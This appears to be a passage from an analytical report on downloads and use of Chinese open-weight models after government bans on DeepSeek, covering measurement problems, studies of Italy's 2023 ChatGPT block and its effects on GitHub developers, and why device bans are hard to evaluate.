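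Most of this growth came from developers other than DeepSeek. Qwen models had 942 million downloads by March 2026, while models from all other Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, had about 208 million combined. Meta's Llama models had 476 million. Governments had aimed most of their orders at DeepSeek, so the rise in China's total is a poor guide to how those orders affected DeepSeek's downloads.

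The ranking is different on OpenRouter, where DeepSeek had 31.1% of the traffic to leading open models in January 2026, more than any other developer. Lambert and Brand attribute the difference to model size. Qwen comes in many small versions, and models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads they tracked. DeepSeek's popular models are very large, so customers tend to pay a host to run them.

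Lambert and Brand compared each model's downloads with a target for models of its size. DeepSeek V3.2 fell well below its target, while two American models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, reached 17 to 20 times theirs. Legal caution after the bans could have contributed to this gap, but the simpler explanation is that users of large models preferred other models. Zhipu's GLM 4.7 also fell well short of its target, although the federal orders to remove DeepSeek did not cover it.

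Like the early counts for R1, these figures count file requests, not users. If a software company's automatic tests fetch a small Qwen model 40 times a day, they add 14,600 downloads in a year but no new users. A delivery company that downloads a model once and serves millions of customers from its own copy adds only one download. The figures also leave out other repositories, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. Lambert and Brand think the broad trends are still right because the other data they examined point the same way.

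Derivative models show what developers build on. Qwen's share of new derivatives on Hugging Face rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Llama's fell from a peak of 44% to 11%. The 69% may overstate Qwen's usual share, because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month. Between May 2025 and March 2026, Qwen's share was generally at least 40%. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* reports that Qwen has more derivatives on the site than Meta's and Google's models combined.

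Lambert and Brand identified derivatives by a label that uploaders use to name a model's parent. They counted only derivatives with more than five downloads and excluded copies merely repackaged to run on a home computer. This method misses companies that build products on Qwen without publishing the result, and models uploaded without the label. It also assigns some models to a developer that did only part of the work. If someone retrains DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and labels the new model correctly, the named parent is a DeepSeek model, although its weights originally came from Alibaba.

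### Measuring a national order

The totals above can't show how use changed in Italy or South Korea after their regulators acted against DeepSeek's app. Lambert and Brand sort downloads by the developer's country, not the downloader's, and the OpenRouter figures cover either the whole world or the United States. To measure an order's effect, a researcher would need daily counts of DeepSeek users in that country from before and after the order.

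App-store downloads would be a misleading measure of use. During South Korea's suspension, the Korean stores withdrew DeepSeek, which stopped only new installations. Downloads from those stores would have dropped to almost nothing even if nobody had stopped using the app.

Counts of active users would be better, but they would have to include website visitors, since someone who could no longer install the app might have opened DeepSeek in a browser instead. But website counts can place visitors in the wrong country, because a VPN can make someone in Milan appear to be in Zurich.

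The timing of Italy's order also makes its effect hard to measure. The order came ten days after R1's release, when public curiosity was at its height, so use might have fallen in the following weeks anyway as people who had tried the chatbot once lost interest. A researcher could compare Italy with similar countries where the app stayed in the stores. If daily use fell by 50% in Italy and by 35% in those countries, the order might account for the extra 15 points, but not for the whole 50.

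Hosted services can also lose users for technical reasons. Taboga describes how Moonshot temporarily stopped taking new subscribers after K3's launch because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. If a regulator had issued an order that week, anyone who simply compared user numbers before and after would have mistaken the effect of the capacity shortage for an effect of the order.

An agency's own network and device records would be the most useful evidence for government devices, because they could show how many computers contacted DeepSeek's servers in the month before a ban and how many tried afterwards. Virginia's required written confirmations from its agencies and the US Agriculture Department's blocked attempt are weaker evidence, since neither gives a compliance rate.

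### Italy's ChatGPT block of 2023

Economists have studied an earlier Italian case in more detail. In 2023, the Garante's ban on ChatGPT cut off users in Italy for about four weeks. The block was sudden and applied to one country, so researchers could compare Italians with people in neighbouring countries who still had access.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared the four working days from 27 to 30 March with those from 3 to 6 April, stopping before the Easter holiday. They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the other countries from the change in Italy. If the share of active programmers fell by two percentage points in Italy and three elsewhere, the method would attribute a gain of one point to the block.

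On a typical day, about 23% of the users did some productive work on the site. The block had no clear effect on this share overall (an estimated rise of 0.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.8). But Italians became less likely to close issues (reports of bugs and other tasks). The daily chance fell by about 0.45 percentage points from an average of 1.4%.

Surprisingly, less experienced users, defined as those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, became about 2 percentage points more likely to do productive work on a given day. Project owners also accepted more of the changes these users proposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that they could not easily correct, but the researchers could not rule out that it had just distracted the beginners.

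*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), the first version of the 2024 paper, reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% for two business days. That figure covered only software releases (finished versions that others can download) by users who listed an employer or other organisation. Only about 2.4% of these users made a release on a given day, and the estimated fall was 1.2 percentage points. Three broader measures of their activity showed no significant change over those two days. The 2024 paper replaced this version, so the 50% is not a good estimate of how much work Italian programmers lost.

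Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same block over a longer period and reached a different conclusion. Their data covered 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week block to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%, measured by the projects developers started, the code they saved and the changes they submitted. Developers also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages. When access returned, they reviewed and discussed each other's work 9.6% more.

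The two studies disagree most clearly about beginners, who did better without ChatGPT in the first and lost the most productivity in the second. Bonabi and colleagues attribute the differences to the length of the study, since software projects go through cycles of writing, testing and feedback that take longer than four days. The explanation is reasonable, and their estimate is probably the better guide to the effects of a lasting ban. But a 16-week period also allows more time for something unrelated to the ban to affect Italy and not France or Portugal.

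### How Italians got round the block

Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for signs that people were evading the block. They compared Italy with a weighted combination of other EU countries that had followed a similar path beforehand. Italian searches for VPNs were 52 points higher than in the comparison group on the first working day, and about 21 points higher on average over the week. These are points on Google's index, which sets the busiest day in the period to 100, not percentages of all searches.

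Searches for VPNs don't show whether people went on to use them, so the researchers also examined use of Tor, a free network that hides where a user is connecting from. Use of Tor's ordinary entry points barely changed. Use of its bridges, unlisted entry points that are harder for a website to recognise and block, rose by nearly 10% over the week. Some Italians evidently made an effort to get around the block, but neither measure shows how many reached ChatGPT.

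When some people evade a block, its measured effect is smaller than it would be if everyone lost access. If a quarter of the developers had kept using ChatGPT through a VPN, an average loss of 6.4% would mean a loss of about 8.5% for the others. Bonabi and colleagues tested for this and concluded that VPNs and alternative chatbots were unlikely to have changed their results much. Many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on their equipment, as Kreitmeir and Raschky point out, so evasion may have been more common at home than at work.

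The ChatGPT block is an imperfect guide to bans on R1 or K3 because OpenAI had not published ChatGPT's weights. Anyone evading the block had to reach OpenAI's servers, so they had a reason to look for a VPN. Someone who loses access to DeepSeek's website can use the same model through an American host or download a copy, and neither requires a VPN. The search data that revealed evasion in 2023 could therefore show none under these bans, even if most users kept using the model.

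Losing access would probably be less disruptive too. In 2023, Italian programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a more specialised coding assistant, but the rival chatbots Claude and Bard had only just appeared. By 2026 a programmer who lost one Chinese model had many others to choose from. Unlike a four-week block, a permanent ban also gives companies a reason to replace a model properly instead of waiting for it to come back.

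### Why rising use doesn't show that a device ban failed

Use of Chinese models in the United States rose while federal agencies and at least 17 states were banning DeepSeek from their devices. It would be a mistake to conclude that the bans failed, because they applied to few people. In round numbers, the federal government has 2.7 million civilian employees, including postal workers, and 1.3 million active-duty troops, in a country of about 340 million:

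4 million ÷ 340 million ≈ 1.2%

Counting contractors and state employees would raise the share, but even if it tripled, the bans would cover less than 4% of the population, and mostly only at work.

A device ban can have little effect on the national total. Suppose, hypothetically, that 5% of Americans, or 17 million people, use DeepSeek, and that federal workers are as likely to use it as anyone else, which makes 200,000 of them users. If a ban made all of those workers stop, at home as well as at work, 16.8 million users would remain. If the number of other users then grew by half, the total would reach 25.2 million, 48% more than before the ban, even with full compliance.

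A drop in DeepSeek's traffic would not prove that a device ban had worked either, since users might have moved to Qwen or Kimi because those models were better. The August 2026 figures are too early to measure the public effect of the Department of Homeland Security's removal order, which became public only in October.

Self-hosting is the largest gap in the data. According to Uren, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China warned that figures from routing services could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese open-weight models. The first finding in their report is that these models are already widely used across the American economy but that much of the use is "hard to track". A ban could widen this gap. If the government threatened hosts and some of their customers moved to private servers, OpenRouter's figures would fall by more than actual use.

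No country offers a clean comparison either. In the United States, device bans coincided with threats of sanctions, congressional inquiries and a wave of cheap new models, and their effects on use are hard to separate. Countries that restricted DeepSeek early may already have had more cautious officials and companies, so use there may have been low before the ban. And because the weights were available worldwide, countries with and without bans differed mainly in their rules for officials or their access to the app.

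Hugging Face recorded hundreds of millions of downloads of Chinese models after the first bans, so it was still supplying the files.
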